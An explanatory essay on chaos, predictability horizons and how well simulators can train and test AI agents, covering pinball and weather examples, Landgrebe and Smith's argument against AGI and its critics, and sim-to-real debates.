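# Can complex environments be simulated well enough to train and test AI systems?

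## Chaos, simulation and what it means for a simulation to be faithful

A simulation is a computation that imitates how a real system changes over time. It starts from a description of the system's present state, applies a rule to get the state a moment later, and repeats. Engineers use simulations to train and test AI systems that act, called agents, because mistakes in a simulation break nothing and a computer can run years of practice in days. An agent observes something and chooses an action, which affects what it observes next. The rule it uses to choose is called its policy.

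Many environments where people want agents to act are chaotic or have chaotic parts. In a chaotic system, nearby states move apart exponentially fast on average, so a small error soon becomes a large one and no simulation can follow the system for long. People disagree about how much this matters for agents, partly because they use "accurate" to mean several different things.

### Training and testing in a simulator

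Suppose a team wants a program to play a real pinball machine. Learning on the machine would take months and wear out the flippers, so the team writes a simulator. The simulator's state is the ball's position and velocity and the angles of the flippers, and its rules cover rolling, bouncing and scoring. At every simulated millisecond, the program reads the state and uses its policy to choose whether to fire a flipper, and the simulator computes the next state. A run like this, in which each predicted state is the input to the next prediction, is called a rollout. After each batch of rollouts, a learning algorithm adjusts the policy to make the choices that tended to come before high scores more likely.

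To test the agent, the team freezes its policy, runs perhaps 10,000 new simulated games, and records the average score and how often the ball drains immediately. Then the team connects the agent to the real machine. The sim-to-real gap is the difference between the agent's performance in simulation and in the real environment.

Instead of writing the rules by hand, the team could film thousands of real games and fit a neural network that predicts the next state from the present one. A simulator learned from data is called a world model. The team could also train the policy across many simulators that differ in friction, slope and bumper strength, hoping that the real machine will resemble one more variation. This is called domain randomization. An open-loop policy fires the flippers on a timetable fixed before launch. A closed-loop policy tracks the ball and corrects each action as it goes,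 so it may need a good prediction only until its next observation.

### The predictability horizon

How long can the simulated ball stay close to the real one? The standard treatment appears in Boffetta, Cencini and colleagues, in *Predictability*, a review of the mathematics. Start two copies of a system in states a small distance δ₀ apart. As long as the distance stays small, it grows on average as

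δ(t) ≈ δ₀ e^(λt)

where λ is the Lyapunov exponent, the average exponential rate at which nearby states separate. To compute it, one takes the logarithm of the growth factor, divides by the elapsed time, and averages over a very long run. If λ is positive and the motion stays within bounds, the system is chaotic.

Now let Δ be the largest error that the user of the forecast can tolerate. The forecast fails at the time T when δ(T) = Δ, that is, when δ₀ e^(λT) = Δ. Dividing by δ₀ and taking logarithms gives the predictability horizon:

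T = (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ₀)

The prediction horizon grows only logarithmically as the initial error shrinks. Halving the error adds ln 2/λ to the horizon, and each tenfold reduction adds about 2.3/λ, though each is presumably harder to achieve than the last. The formula is an estimate, since Lyapunov exponents strictly describe infinitely small errors over infinitely long times, while real forecasts have finite errors and cover finite periods.

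*You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* (Heninger, 2023), written for AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, analyses a simplified pinball machine. The machine has three round disks at the corners of a triangle, each with radius R = 2 cm and at least L = 5 cm from its neighbours. The ball moves at constant speed on a flat, frictionless board and bounces perfectly.

Two parallel launch paths a tiny distance db apart meet the first disk at slightly different points. Seen from the disk's centre, those points differ by an angle dθ = db/(R cos θ), where θ measures how far off-centre the ball strikes. Because a ball leaves a disk at the same angle at which it arrives, the outgoing paths differ in direction by 2dθ. The next disk is at least L away, so the gap between the paths grows to at least 2L dθ by the time they reach it. Since cos θ is never more than 1, the new gap is at least (2L/R)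 db, which is 5 db with these dimensions.

So the error grows at least fivefold per bounce, and λ is at least ln 5, about 1.6 per bounce. An initial error of 10⁻¹⁰ m, roughly the width of an atom, grows by a factor of 5¹² in 12 bounces and reaches 2.4 cm. That exceeds the radius of a disk, so one ball could strike a disk dead centre while the other misses it. With a camera a thousand times coarser, accurate to a tenth of a micrometre, the error would exceed the radius at about the eighth bounce. Measuring a thousand times more precisely therefore extends the prediction by only about four bounces (ln 1000/ln 5 ≈ 4.3).

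Heninger treats the width of an atom as the limit quantum mechanics sets on precision, which seems too strong. For an 80-gram steel ball, the uncertainty principle alone would allow a precision nearer 10⁻¹⁷ m, though heat and rough surfaces limit precision long before that point. But his conclusion barely depends on this limit, because ten million times more precision extends the prediction horizon from about 12 bounces to about 22.

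### Wrong start, wrong rules

The calculation so far assumes that the simulator's rules are perfect and that its only flaw is initial-condition error, which comes from not knowing the starting state exactly. A simulator can also have model error, which comes from equations or learned rules that differ from those of the real system. The idealized board has no slope, friction or spring-loaded bumpers, so its predictions for a real machine would be wrong from the start, however precisely the ball's starting state was measured.

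Chaos amplifies both kinds of error, but the remedies differ. Suppose one disk sits a tenth of a millimetre from where the simulator has it. The first bounce off that disk shifts the ball's path by about that much, and three or four bounces later the simulated ball and the real one are on different paths. To fix this, someone has to measure the disk, because a better camera pointed at the ball would not correct the disk's position in the simulator.

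### The weather's two weeks

Weather forecasters have worked on both errors for decades. Zhang, Sun and colleagues report in *What Is the Predictability Limit of Midlatitude Weather?* that useful forecasts of day-to-day weather reached about 10 days at the time of their study, up from 7 days thirty years earlier. To estimate how much further forecasts could reach, they used the 9-km global model of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts to run ten 20-day forecasts from each of six starting dates, with the differences between the starting states reduced to a tenth of present uncertainty. They treated the model as perfect, so that only initial-condition error counted. Reducing that error extended useful forecasts by up to 5 days, which puts the limit at about two weeks.

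Five days per tenfold improvement corresponds to an error that doubles every day and a half. If that rate stayed fixed, the horizon formula would give another five days for each further tenfold improvement, without limit. Edward Lorenz, the MIT meteorologist who pioneered chaos theory, argued in 1969 that there is a limit, because the atmosphere has motions of many sizes, and errors in the small ones double faster and spread to the larger ones. A finer measurement confines the initial error to smaller motions, where it grows faster. In his model, motions the size of a cumulus cloud are predictable for about an hour, storm systems for a few days and the largest motions for a few weeks. However small the initial error, these ranges stay finite unless it is zero.

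Brisch and Kantz (2019) show how this can happen in *Power law error growth in multi-hierarchical chaotic systems*. They link five chaotic systems in a chain. The motions in each system are a tenth the size of those in the one above and twice as fast. If an error needs a time τ to grow tenfold at the top level, it needs about τ/2 one level down, τ/4 below that, and so on. If the chain had infinitely many levels, these times would still add up to a finite total, τ(1 + ½ + ¼ + …) = 2τ.

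In their general version, an error of size E grows at a rate a·E^(−β) instead of the constant rate λ, with a and β both positive. The horizon becomes

T = (Δ^β − δ₀^β)/(aβ)

and as δ₀ shrinks to zero, T approaches Δ^β/(aβ) and stops there. Brisch and Kantz fitted a and β to published results from the main American global forecast model and got a ceiling of 15 to 16 days. With their values, a starting error of 10 per cent of the maximum gives a horizon of about 12 days, 1 per cent gives 15.0, and 0.1 per cent gives 15.7. The fit is rough evidence, since they read the data points off a printed graph, and the graph describes a forecast model's behaviour and not the air's.

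The two-week limit on weather prediction has not been proved mathematically. According to *Quantum Reality, Complex Numbers and the Meteorological Butterfly Effect*, whether the equations of fluid motion have a finite horizon is an open problem with a million-dollar prize attached. Kerry Emanuel, a co-author of the midlatitude study, therefore overstated the case when he said in a Penn State announcement that Lorenz "proved" that weather has a horizon even in principle. Lorenz's result also depends on how quickly the energy of the motions falls off towards small scales; if it falls steeply enough, the limit may vanish. *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (Vonich and Hakim, 2025) traces the two-week figure to a separate source, a 1966 report by Charney and colleagues, who found that errors in an early atmospheric model doubled every five days.

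Vonich and Hakim also challenge the two-week limit. For 732 starting times in 2020, they adjusted the initial state given to GraphCast, an AI weather model, until its forecast matched the weather that followed. This reduced the error at ten days by 86 per cent on average, and in a subset of longer runs useful skill lasted 27.5 days. Part of the adjustment was probably compensating for GraphCast's own model error, because the same adjusted states reduced the four-day error by only 21 per cent in a different model, Pangu-Weather, compared with 62 per cent in GraphCast. The method needs the future weather as an input, so two weeks remains the working limit for real forecasts, though it looks less secure as a law of nature.

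### What chaos is not

Chaos, randomness, complexity and expense are separate problems, though arguments about simulators tend to treat them as one. A chaotic system is deterministic, so it always takes the same course from exactly the same state, whereas a random system can take different ones. *Complexity Characterization of Dynamical Systems Through Predictability*, by Cecconi, Falcioni and Vulpiani, formally distinguishes the two by how much new information a system yields per unit of time as it is observed at finer and finer resolution. This rate levels off at a finite value for a chaotic system but rises without limit for a random system with continuous states. The two can look alike through instruments of limited resolution, and neither can be forecast far ahead. Both may still have stable statistics. For example, a program can reproduce the long-run frequencies of a die very well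 even though it cannot predict the next throw.

Chaos also doesn't require many parts. One ball and three disks are enough, while a church clock with hundreds of parts keeps regular time. Boffetta and colleagues treat size as a separate obstacle, because it is impossible to handle all the data that describe a single state of a large body. Physicists got around this with statistical mechanics, which predicts averages without tracking individual molecules.

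Tracing the pinball's path takes little computation, and Heninger observes that a straightedge and compass are enough. Prediction is limited by how many digits of the starting position are known. By a result in Cecconi and colleagues, following a chaotic path takes λ/ln 2 bits of information per unit of time, which is at least 2.3 bits per bounce for the pinball. Those bits have to come from measurement, so a faster processor cannot supply them. *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues, 2026) reports that some AI weather models run up to 10,000 to 100,000 times faster than conventional ones. That speed makes it possible to run more forecasts, but it does not improve our knowledge of the initial state.

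### Three kinds of accuracy

A simulation has trajectory accuracy if it follows the particular course of events that the real system takes, within the tolerance Δ. For example, a correct forecast of rain in Paris next Tuesday has trajectory accuracy. The horizon formula directly limits only this kind of accuracy. Zhang and colleagues describe a 15-day forecast, begun on 24 December 2015, that lost trajectory accuracy and missed a cold surge in which most of northern Europe was more than 5°C colder than normal. A second run, with minutely different starting conditions, predicted slightly warmer weather than usual in northern Europe and extreme cold over most of the contiguous United States.

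Yet each run looked like weather. The forecasts in that set were nearly indistinguishable from random samples of the climate for the date. They were close to statistically accurate, meaning that events occurred with the right frequencies and correlations, though not in the order in which they really happen. Climate projections aim for this kind of accuracy. *Artificial intelligence pathways from weather to climate* (Beucler, Neelin and colleagues, 2026) describes the goal of these projections as estimating how the statistics of the Earth system change under altered conditions, rather than predicting what will happen on a given day decades from now. Model error could still distort these statistics.

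A simulation has decision accuracy if it ranks the agent's possible actions or policies in the same order as the real environment would. Whether it does depends on which options are being compared. When Beucler and colleagues compared forecasts of Typhoon Saola, a 2023 storm, the predicted tracks were broadly realistic for the first few days, but the AI models struggled with the storm's intensity. A captain could have relied on such a forecast to choose between a northern and a southern route, but a port manager who closes the cranes above a certain wind speed could have made the wrong decision by using it.

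Faithfulness also differs from having a small sim-to-real gap. A pinball simulator that scores every policy 20% too high has a gap but still ranks the policies correctly. Another simulator might get the average score right but put the two best policies in the wrong order.

A model that imitates a system more closely does not always forecast it better. Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, trained neural networks on data from a small chaotic system in which 8 slow variables interact with 256 fast ones. A network that saw only the slow variables, at coarse intervals, forecast them with roughly a seventh of the error of a network that saw everything. But it was a less faithful copy of the system, because its errors grew about eight times more slowly than errors in the true system do. They found a similar trade-off in the weather model Pangu-Weather.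 The version that steps forward a day at a time stayed skilful for 9.3 days but lacked the rapid growth of tiny errors, while the version that steps an hour at a time came closer to that growth but stayed skilful for only 2.0 days. They attribute this to the fast detail that coarse data leave out, though a model that takes 24 times as many steps also has 24 times as many chances to add errors of its own.

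Pinball players get around the horizon by catching the ball on a flipper, aiming it up a ramp, and keeping it away from the disks, where nobody can predict its path, as Heninger notes. A simulator that could not follow the ball through 12 bounces might still teach a program to play this way, as long as it ranked the ramp shot above an uncontrolled one. Simulators of other complex environments also lose trajectory accuracy at the horizon, and their rules are never exactly right. The question is whether they can still have enough statistical and decision accuracy to train an agent and to show beforehand how it will behave. One view is that for complex systems this is impossible in principle. Another is that simulators fail in practice, especially where people are involved or where the failures that matter are ones nobody has yet seen. A third is that simulation is already adequate for many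 purposes.

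## The view that complex systems cannot be modelled well enough in principle

The most developed version of this view is in the book *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, in which Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith argue that computers could never match human intelligence, for mathematical reasons. Landgrebe founded a German AI company, and Smith is a philosopher known for his work on ontology, the study of what kinds of things exist. Both expect AI built for particular tasks to be very useful. Their argument is against artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI that at least equals human intelligence, or that copes with the problems of the human world about as well as people do.

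They are arguing about minds and barely discuss simulators, but their argument depends on a premise about all complex systems. If that premise is true, it also rules out faithfully simulating a city, a market or a busy household for an agent to practise in.

### The argument and its key premise

Slightly shortened, and with their labels, the argument runs:

- **A1.** An AGI would need intelligence at least comparable to a human being's.
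- **A2.** The only way to engineer such intelligence is to emulate the human brain and nervous system in software.
- **B1.** To emulate a system's behaviour in software, one needs a mathematical model that predicts that behaviour.
- **B2.** Nobody can build such a model of a complex system.
- **B3.** The human brain and nervous system form a complex system.
- **B4.** So nobody can emulate them in software.
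- **C.** So AGI is impossible.

The conclusion follows from the premises, and B2 carries most of the weight. It depends on a distinction between complex systems and what they call logic systems, whose behaviour people can predict almost exactly with mathematics and logic. A nuclear reactor is a logic system while it runs normally, and becomes a complex one when it gets out of control. All organisms are complex systems. They list seven properties that mark a system as complex:

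1. It evolves: parts come and go, and new kinds of part and interaction appear.
2. Its parts interact according to what kind of part they are, and a part can change its role. Proteins in a cell behave this way, whereas Newton's planets differ only in mass and motion.
3. Several of the basic physical forces act in it at once.
4. It is non-ergodic, which means that averaging over its possible states does not reveal how it will behave over time.
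5. It is driven: a supply of energy keeps it from settling into equilibrium.
6. It depends on context, because the boundary between the system and its surroundings keeps shifting.
7. It shows deterministic chaos.

Chaos is only one of seven obstacles. Evolution and context dependence differ from chaos because they can change the rules a system follows, so a model that was right last year may be wrong this year.

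B2 is Landgrebe and Smith's claim that nobody can build "synoptic and adequate" models of complex systems, meaning models good enough to engineer something that meets the requirements for emulating intelligence. They use "impossible" in a strong sense, comparing AGI to a perpetual motion machine. Their example of a mathematical impossibility is the halting problem: no program can work out, for every program, whether it will eventually stop.

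The second edition of *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (Landgrebe and Smith, 2025) keeps this core argument. It adds a chapter on the status of physics before the chapters on complex systems, and simulation now appears in the title of the chapter on transhumanism and mind uploading.

### Why Go is an exception

DeepMind's program AlphaGo learned to beat people at the board game Go through reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error method that the pinball team used. Landgrebe and Smith call this a stunning achievement, but they think the method works only in confined settings completely determined by rules. The rules of Go fix every legal move and its result, so a simulated game of Go is a real game of Go, and there is no sim-to-real gap. Landgrebe and Smith accept that the games AlphaGo played against itself were synthetic data fully adequate to the problem.

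In an earlier paper, *There is no Artificial General Intelligence*, Landgrebe and Smith (2019) add that a machine has to be able to score practice games automatically, because a program may need millions or even billions of them. Go meets this condition, but in their view conversation does not, because nobody wins a conversation in a way that a machine could score consistently. Microsoft's chatbot XiaoIce used turns per session as its measure of success, and Landgrebe and Smith doubt that this would produce talk that impressed anyone.

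They accept that the method could extend to clearing debris, where a machine can count the pieces it removes. But clearing debris is a physical task, and no rulebook determines what happens next. Their own example is therefore not a rule-bound game, and the condition that matters seems to be automatic scoring.

### From minds to training environments

Applying the argument to simulated training means replacing the mind with the environment. Landgrebe and Smith partly do this themselves, since B2 covers every complex system, not only brains. Rapaport (2024), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, quotes a passage in which they add that every AI agent will have to cope with an environment that complex systems generate. Landgrebe and Smith have also objected to one kind of simulated practice, in which researchers trained a chatbot by reinforcement learning on utterances generated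 by a neural network. They called the results "appalling" and said that such data violated basic principles of experimental design.

The full argument about environments would go like this:

- **E1.** To train or test an agent in simulation, one needs a mathematical model that predicts how the environment will behave.
- **E2.** Nobody can build such a model of a complex system (this is B2).
- **E3.** Many environments where people want agents to work are complex systems.
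- **E4.** So nobody can adequately train or test agents for those environments in simulation.

Landgrebe and Smith assert E2 and E3. E1 and the conclusion are inferences from their position. E1 adapts B1, which is about emulation, where the model has to do what the original does. A training simulator only has to teach the agent to choose well, which requires decision accuracy. So someone could accept everything Landgrebe and Smith say about brains and still reject E1.

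The inference is stronger for testing. Rapaport quotes their view that self-driving cars need the kind of reliability that a mathematical proof provides, and that this is unattainable where complex systems are involved. No simulated test could meet that standard. Rapaport answers that people drive without any such proof. He says what matters is whether the total number of serious accidents falls, even if the cars have some new kinds of accident that human drivers do not. This standard is lower, and people can check it by counting accidents.

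### Is an imperfect model good enough?

William Rapaport, a computer scientist and philosopher at the University at Buffalo, where Smith also works, objects mainly that B2 has no proof. Mathematicians proved the halting problem unsolvable by deriving a contradiction from the assumption that someone had solved it. Landgrebe and Smith instead review the known kinds of model and find each one inadequate, which shows at most that nobody can model complex systems with present mathematics. To rule out future mathematics, they argue that the advance required would have to exceed the invention of calculus, and they cite the pessimism of physicists such as Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg. Rapaport points out that people before Newton could have argued in the same way that calculus was impossible.

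Landgrebe and Smith's 2024 reply makes this problem worse. In it, they trace the limit to the foundations of human mathematical skill, which they call almost certainly biological, and argue that people can describe regularities mathematically but not irregularities. But in their book, they define mathematical impossibility as something that does not come from any shortcoming of human brains. Human mathematicians may have such a limit, but that is a different and weaker claim than the one about the halting problem. The limit also would not obviously apply to a model that a computer fits to data without anyone writing down its equations.

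Rapaport also argues that imperfect models may be enough. A balloonist has no use for a model that tracks every atom of gas, because the extra detail would get in the way. Every model leaves things out, and Rapaport thinks this is part of what makes it possible to act on one. Landgrebe and Smith replied that perfection plays no role in their argument. Their definition supports this, since an "adequate" model only has to be good enough for its purpose. But then they need to show that the available models fall short for each purpose, which they cannot do with a general statement about complex systems.

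Their one general reason, as quoted by Rapaport, is that even an approximation of a complex system must fail because its results will deviate exponentially from reality. Rapaport reads this as a point about how much computation is needed, but it looks more like the ordinary growth of error in a chaotic system. If so, it shows that approximations eventually stop following the system's trajectory accurately, but not that they get its statistics wrong or rank an agent's options incorrectly.

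The reply's division of systems into complex and logic systems raises a further difficulty. In the reply, Landgrebe and Smith say that any one of the seven properties makes a system complex. By that test, Heninger's three-disk pinball machine is complex because it is chaotic, even though a page of geometry describes it completely. The solar system is also complex, since the planets' orbits are chaotic over many millions of years, yet the reply treats it as a system that can be approximated well as a logic system. People can predict the planets' positions because the orbits stay predictable for much longer than anyone needs. The difference between the planets and the weather is therefore one of degree, and it depends on what the forecast is for.

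Jonathan Simon, a philosopher at the Université de Montréal, raises the objection that bears most directly on training environments. He thinks a possible argument confuses two meanings of "cope": people cope with complex surroundings, a computer could do so only with adequate models of them, and no such models exist. People don't cope with hurricanes or stock market crashes if coping means doing as well as someone with an adequate model would. If it means getting by, rough and often mistaken models are enough, and a computer can have those too.

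Landgrebe and Smith agreed that the coping argument is flawed, but said that it was Simon's and that their own book rests on the impossibility of emulating the brain. This reply may answer the objection to the book, but it undermines their argument about environments. An agent in training has to cope with its surroundings, not emulate them, so E1 is a version of the coping argument they rejected.

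Simon also distinguishes a model accurate enough to predict where a particular hurricane will come ashore from a model that generates realistic hurricanes. The second could be possible even if the first is not. He makes the related point that simple computer programs can produce complex behaviour. They replied that producing output like a complex system's does not make a program a complex system. This hardly matters for training, because an agent learning to steer ships through storms needs storms that behave realistically, whatever program produces them.

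### What language models did to the premise

Conversation provides a test of B2, because Landgrebe and Smith took a definite position on it before the present language models existed. In 2019 they set the standard that a machine should be able to talk about an open-ended range of topics without the person having to make special efforts because it is a machine. They argued that no machine would meet this standard, for three reasons: dialogue does not satisfy the conditions for any known type of mathematical model, it varies so much that nobody could ever collect enough training data, and much of what people mean stays implicit, so it never appears in the data.

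They supported this with examples of AI failures at the time. Chatbots fell back on bland replies such as "I don't know" and became less coherent as conversations went on. GPT-2, an early language model, correctly answered only 4.1 per cent of the questions in one test.

Language models have since overcome most of these failures. Since ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, people have held long, coherent conversations with them on almost any subject. Developers also worked around the scoring problem by asking people which of two answers they preferred, training a second network to predict those preferences, and using its scores as the reward. Rapaport suggests that ChatGPT arguably does produce replies appropriate to a whole conversation, which the book had declared impossible, though he doesn't think it understands what it writes. Astral Codex Ten's *Your Book Review* (2023), an otherwise respectful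 review, similarly argued that language models had already mastered syntax and were making progress on meaning.

Landgrebe and Smith argued in 2024 that ChatGPT had changed nothing. In their view, it computes the most likely continuation of a text and has no knowledge of the world, and chatbots cannot sustain a conversation that meets people's more demanding psychological needs. They added that within a handful of exchanges, a conversation could take more courses than there are stars in the universe, so no training data could cover them all. But a program that generalizes from examples does not need to have seen every case. Go has around 10¹⁷⁰ legal positions, also far more than the number of stars, and they accept that AlphaGo mastered it.

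Language models are useful models of how people talk, whether or not they understand anything, so the premise that complex systems cannot be modelled well enough to be useful has failed. Tests of Pangu-Weather by Hassanzadeh and colleagues support the same conclusion for weather, which everyone agrees is chaotic. The model learned from past weather and could still forecast skilfully for days. These models are useful even though they do not follow a particular person or storm indefinitely.

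One part of the case has held up better. Landgrebe and Smith, as quoted in the Astral Codex Ten review, argue that complex systems keep producing new behaviour, so the distribution a model learns from has changed by the time anyone uses the model. A simulator fitted to last year's shoppers could mislead an agent about next year's, particularly if the shoppers change their habits in response to the agent. This is a good reason to expect errors, but it doesn't show how large they will be or how quickly retraining could correct them.

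### A narrower limit from chaos alone

In AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023), Jeffrey Heninger, who wrote the pinball analysis, and Aysja Johnson make the more modest claim that chaos puts a ceiling on some skills, however intelligent the player. Most people learn to force a draw at noughts and crosses as children, so nobody can do much better. Chess left plenty of room to improve on human play, and computers have been better than the best human since 1997. In pinball, the horizon sets a low ceiling on planning, so a machine would have to beat people in other ways, such as by reacting faster.

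A better simulator cannot raise such a ceiling. A simulator that always starts from exactly the same state might hide it, because an agent could learn a twelve-bounce shot that works every time in simulation but never on the real machine.

Heninger and Johnson apply the same reasoning to brains. They report that the Lyapunov time of chaos in neurons is typically less than a second. They therefore conclude that a simulation of a brain, or even the most accurate copy that physics allows, would stop matching the original's behaviour within a second.

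That figure is probably too short, because it is the Lyapunov time, 1/λ, which must be multiplied by ln(Δ/δ₀) to give the predictability horizon. If the Lyapunov time is half a second and the starting error is a millionth of what the user can tolerate, the horizon is 0.5 × ln 10⁶, or about 7 seconds. Similarly, the weather has a Lyapunov time of about two days but can be usefully forecast for about ten. A horizon of a few seconds is still far too short to predict what a particular person will do tomorrow.

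AI Impacts cites the roundworm *C. elegans* as further evidence that brains are hard to simulate. The worm has only 302 neurons, and biologists have known how they connect since 1986, but nobody has built a simulation that behaves like it. This is weak evidence about chaos, since Heninger and Johnson themselves attribute part of the failure to a lack of funding.

Heninger and Johnson qualify their claims heavily and offer them as a starting point for discussion. Some human behaviour is plainly predictable, either because the relevant parts of the brain are not behaving chaotically or because the chaos has stable statistics. It is also hard to prove that a system with many variables is chaotic. Engineers can design systems to avoid chaos, as city planners try to do with traffic, and can sometimes control a chaotic system by adjusting it repeatedly. There are therefore fewer truly unpredictable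 systems than chaotic ones. Heninger and Johnson also do not accept Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman's suggestion that people with specialized AI tools could compete with a superintelligent AI. They think more intelligence still helps, even where chaos reduces the benefit.

Even if nobody can predict what a particular brain will do, a program might learn the range of things that people do and how often they do them, and then generate human-like behaviour by sampling from that range. This is the qualification that matters most for training environments, because an agent learning to deal with customers would only need to practise on plausible customers, not on an exact copy of any one of them. Heninger and Johnson are unsure whether such sampling would work, because the range of possible behaviour is enormous and the frequencies might themselves shift chaotically.

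## The view that simulation fails in practice where people and unknown failures matter

Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who writes the newsletter Understanding AI, has a more practical objection to simulation than Landgrebe and Smith's claim that complex systems are impossible to model. In *Why I'm skeptical simulation can enable superintelligence*, he answers a reader who suggested that the world, like chess, follows fairly simple rules, those of physics, so an AI could practise in simulated physics as chess programs practise against themselves. Lee accepts that a simulator need not be perfect, only good enough for skills to carry over to the real world, a standard close to decision accuracy. But he thinks that for many difficult problems nobody has the information to build even a simulator that meets this standard.

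### What the builders don't know

Chess played on a computer is still real chess, but a program that designs a successful rocket in simulation has solved a different and probably easier problem than designing a real one. Engineers need measurements from the real world to bring the simulated problem closer to the real one. Waymo, the driverless-taxi company, could check its simulated traffic against tens of millions of miles of real driving.

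Lee contrasts this with a Chinese government that wants an AI to plan an invasion of Taiwan. The government cannot stage practice invasions, and it may not know where Taiwan's troops are, which weapons Taiwan and its allies have kept secret, how morale will hold up, or whether the American public would favour intervening. An AI cannot deduce such facts from first principles. Getting them wrong can cause large errors even without chaos to amplify them. If the simulator leaves out a missile that Taiwan has, the simulated war is wrong as soon as someone fires it.

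Even rockets are hard to simulate, although physicists understand the forces involved. Nobody can simulate a rocket atom by atom, so the simulator's builders must choose what to leave out, and to choose well they need to know how rockets fail. Fuel may slosh in its tank and push the rocket off course. Someone may order a part that cannot stand the heat, or forget a step in the pre-launch checklist. Lee argues that engineers who understood these problems well enough to simulate them could probably just avoid them, while engineers who didn't would easily leave them out of the simulator too.

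His argument works better for the checklist than for the fuel. Sloshing follows from the laws of fluid motion, so a simulator that includes liquid fuel could reveal the problem to engineers who had never thought of it. But nobody could derive a forgotten checklist step from physics. A simulator can reveal unexpected effects only of the mechanisms its builders included.

Some of the mechanisms missing from simulators are mundane. learnycurve's blog post *Reinforcement learning, deterministic chaos, and scaling simulation* repeats a second-hand story about DeepMind researchers whose simulator ignored tiny amounts of wear in a robot's parts. The wear eventually made the trained model more or less useless on the real robot.

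Rodney Brooks, a roboticist then at MIT, gave similar warnings in *Artificial Life and Real Robots* (1992). He thought researchers who did not regularly check their work on real robots would waste effort on problems that real robots never have. He also warned that programs that worked well on simulated robots could fail completely on real ones, because real sensors and motors behave differently and their dynamics are very hard to simulate. Brooks had already argued in *Elephants Don't Play Chess* (1990) that the world is its own best model and that a robot should keep sensing it instead of relying on an internal copy.

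### Walking, hammering and office work

In another essay for Understanding AI in November 2026, Lee used the sim-to-real gap to explain why AI had advanced so unevenly. Models had improved enormously at programming, mathematics and cybersecurity but did not seem close to transforming the work of lawyers, architects, salespeople or professors.

Lee's first example is robots. The company Figure trained a simulated robot to walk. It said that it collected years of demonstrations in a few hours and that the real robot then walked without any adjustment. Researchers who tried to teach a robot to hammer a nail by trial and error in simulation had much less success. Brian Machado, who runs the robotics company Bracket Bot, explained that walking is easier because "the floor doesn't do anything". A hammer shifts in the hand, and if the simulation gets the forces and friction slightly wrong, the robot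 can learn a technique that works only in simulation. Lee thinks most of the valuable work for robots is more like hammering, because it involves objects such as ropes, balloons and half-full wine glasses.

How fast errors grow explains little of this contrast. If nothing corrects it, a small lean in a uniform one-metre pole standing on its end grows about tenfold every 0.6 seconds. A walking robot faces much the same problem, yet walking is the skill that transferred. The robot can correct its lean as it goes, and its simulator had the floor roughly right. A hammer blow is too brief for small errors to grow much, but the simulator can have the grip wrong from the start.

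Programming is like walking in this respect, because a programming language has precise rules and code that works in a training environment will usually work elsewhere. Mathematicians can write proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check them, and a proof that passes is likely to satisfy human mathematicians too. Most other office work also happens on computers, but Lee says that almost every such profession involves dealing with other people and the wider world, which he considers almost impossible to simulate.

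In his earlier essay, he argues that simulating a police officer directing traffic requires simulating the officer's brain as well as his body, which computers are nowhere near able to do. This standard is too high, because a driving agent only needs to practise with simulated officers who gesture as real ones do.

Lee's other reason, which is harder to answer, is that nobody has enough data about what people are thinking. In a contract negotiation, for example, the seller has good reason to hide the lowest price they will accept. Simulated sellers can be given plausible lowest prices, but an agent that practises against them will learn bad habits if those prices are typically too high or too low.

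### Does more intelligence help over long horizons?

*AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, by Barak and Edelman, argues that greater intelligence improves predictions less the further ahead they reach. A sophisticated model predicts tomorrow's weather much better than a simple one, but its advantage shrinks over longer forecasts, until even the best model does no better than a rule of thumb such as the seasonal average. Barak and Edelman expect the same in companies and countries, where large numbers of people affect one another over years. They conclude that AI would be a much better engineer than a person but not a much better chief executive. The argument also applies to simulators, since they are a way of looking ahead. If the argument is right, practising ten-year business strategies in an elaborate simulator would add little to a few sensible rules.

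Barak and Edelman's evidence comes from the cognitive tests that Swedish men took on entering the army. Doctors averaged 7.4, against 6.2 for mayors and 6.7 for chief executives of companies with at least 250 employees. They infer that intelligence matters less in jobs with long horizons. But lawyers and judges averaged 6.8, almost the same as those chief executives. Chief executives' scores also rose with company size, from 5.8 at the smallest firms, though running a larger firm presumably requires longer planning and involves more people.

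Heninger corrects the argument on the AI Impacts page about chaos and AI safety. Chaos lowers the marginal benefit of intelligence, so each further increase helps less. It does not necessarily lower the skill needed to perform as well as possible, because good rules of thumb are hard to find and learn to use. For instance, forecasters had to collect decades of records before they could use seasonal averages, but a cleverer forecaster gets little more out of the same averages. Heninger adds that the Swedish scores could simply reflect a trade-off between intelligence and other skills that chief executives need, such as charisma.

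A long-term plan does not always need a detailed forecast, either. On the LessWrong forum, a commenter on the AI Impacts essay *Superintelligence is not omniscience* argued that a capable AI would make plans that do not rely on predicting the unpredictable. Another commenter on the forum, responding to *AI will change the world but won't take it over*, called Barak and Edelman's use of chaos theory a mistake. The theory describes systems that stay within bounds and gradually lose all trace of where they started, whereas wealth and technology have kept growing for a long time. A company might therefore gain from steady investment in research even if it could not predict any single year's sales.

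Barak and Edelman give another reason, unrelated to chaos, to doubt training for long horizons. Suppose an agent receives a reward only after H steps, and at each step has a 1 per cent chance of making a mistake from which it cannot recover. It reaches the end with probability 0.99^H. That is 37 per cent for 100 steps, but only about one attempt in 23,000 for 1,000 steps, so the agent almost never gets a reward to learn from. This would happen even in a perfect simulator. But a simulator lets the agent go back to an earlier position and try something else, which Barak and Edelman point out is possible in chess but not in the real world.

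### A world bigger than the agent

Amii's *AI Seminar Series 2023* (2023) summarizes the "big world hypothesis" of Khurram Javed and Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning. The hypothesis is that for many problems the world is orders of magnitude larger than the agent, so the agent cannot represent the best policy. It has to approximate that policy, and the best approximation may depend on where the agent is and what is happening.

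Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) write in *The World Is Bigger!* that an agent with limited capacity does best by continually adapting instead of settling on a fixed solution. They set out a formal problem in which an agent is constrained however large its capacity, because it is part of the environment it is trying to deal with.

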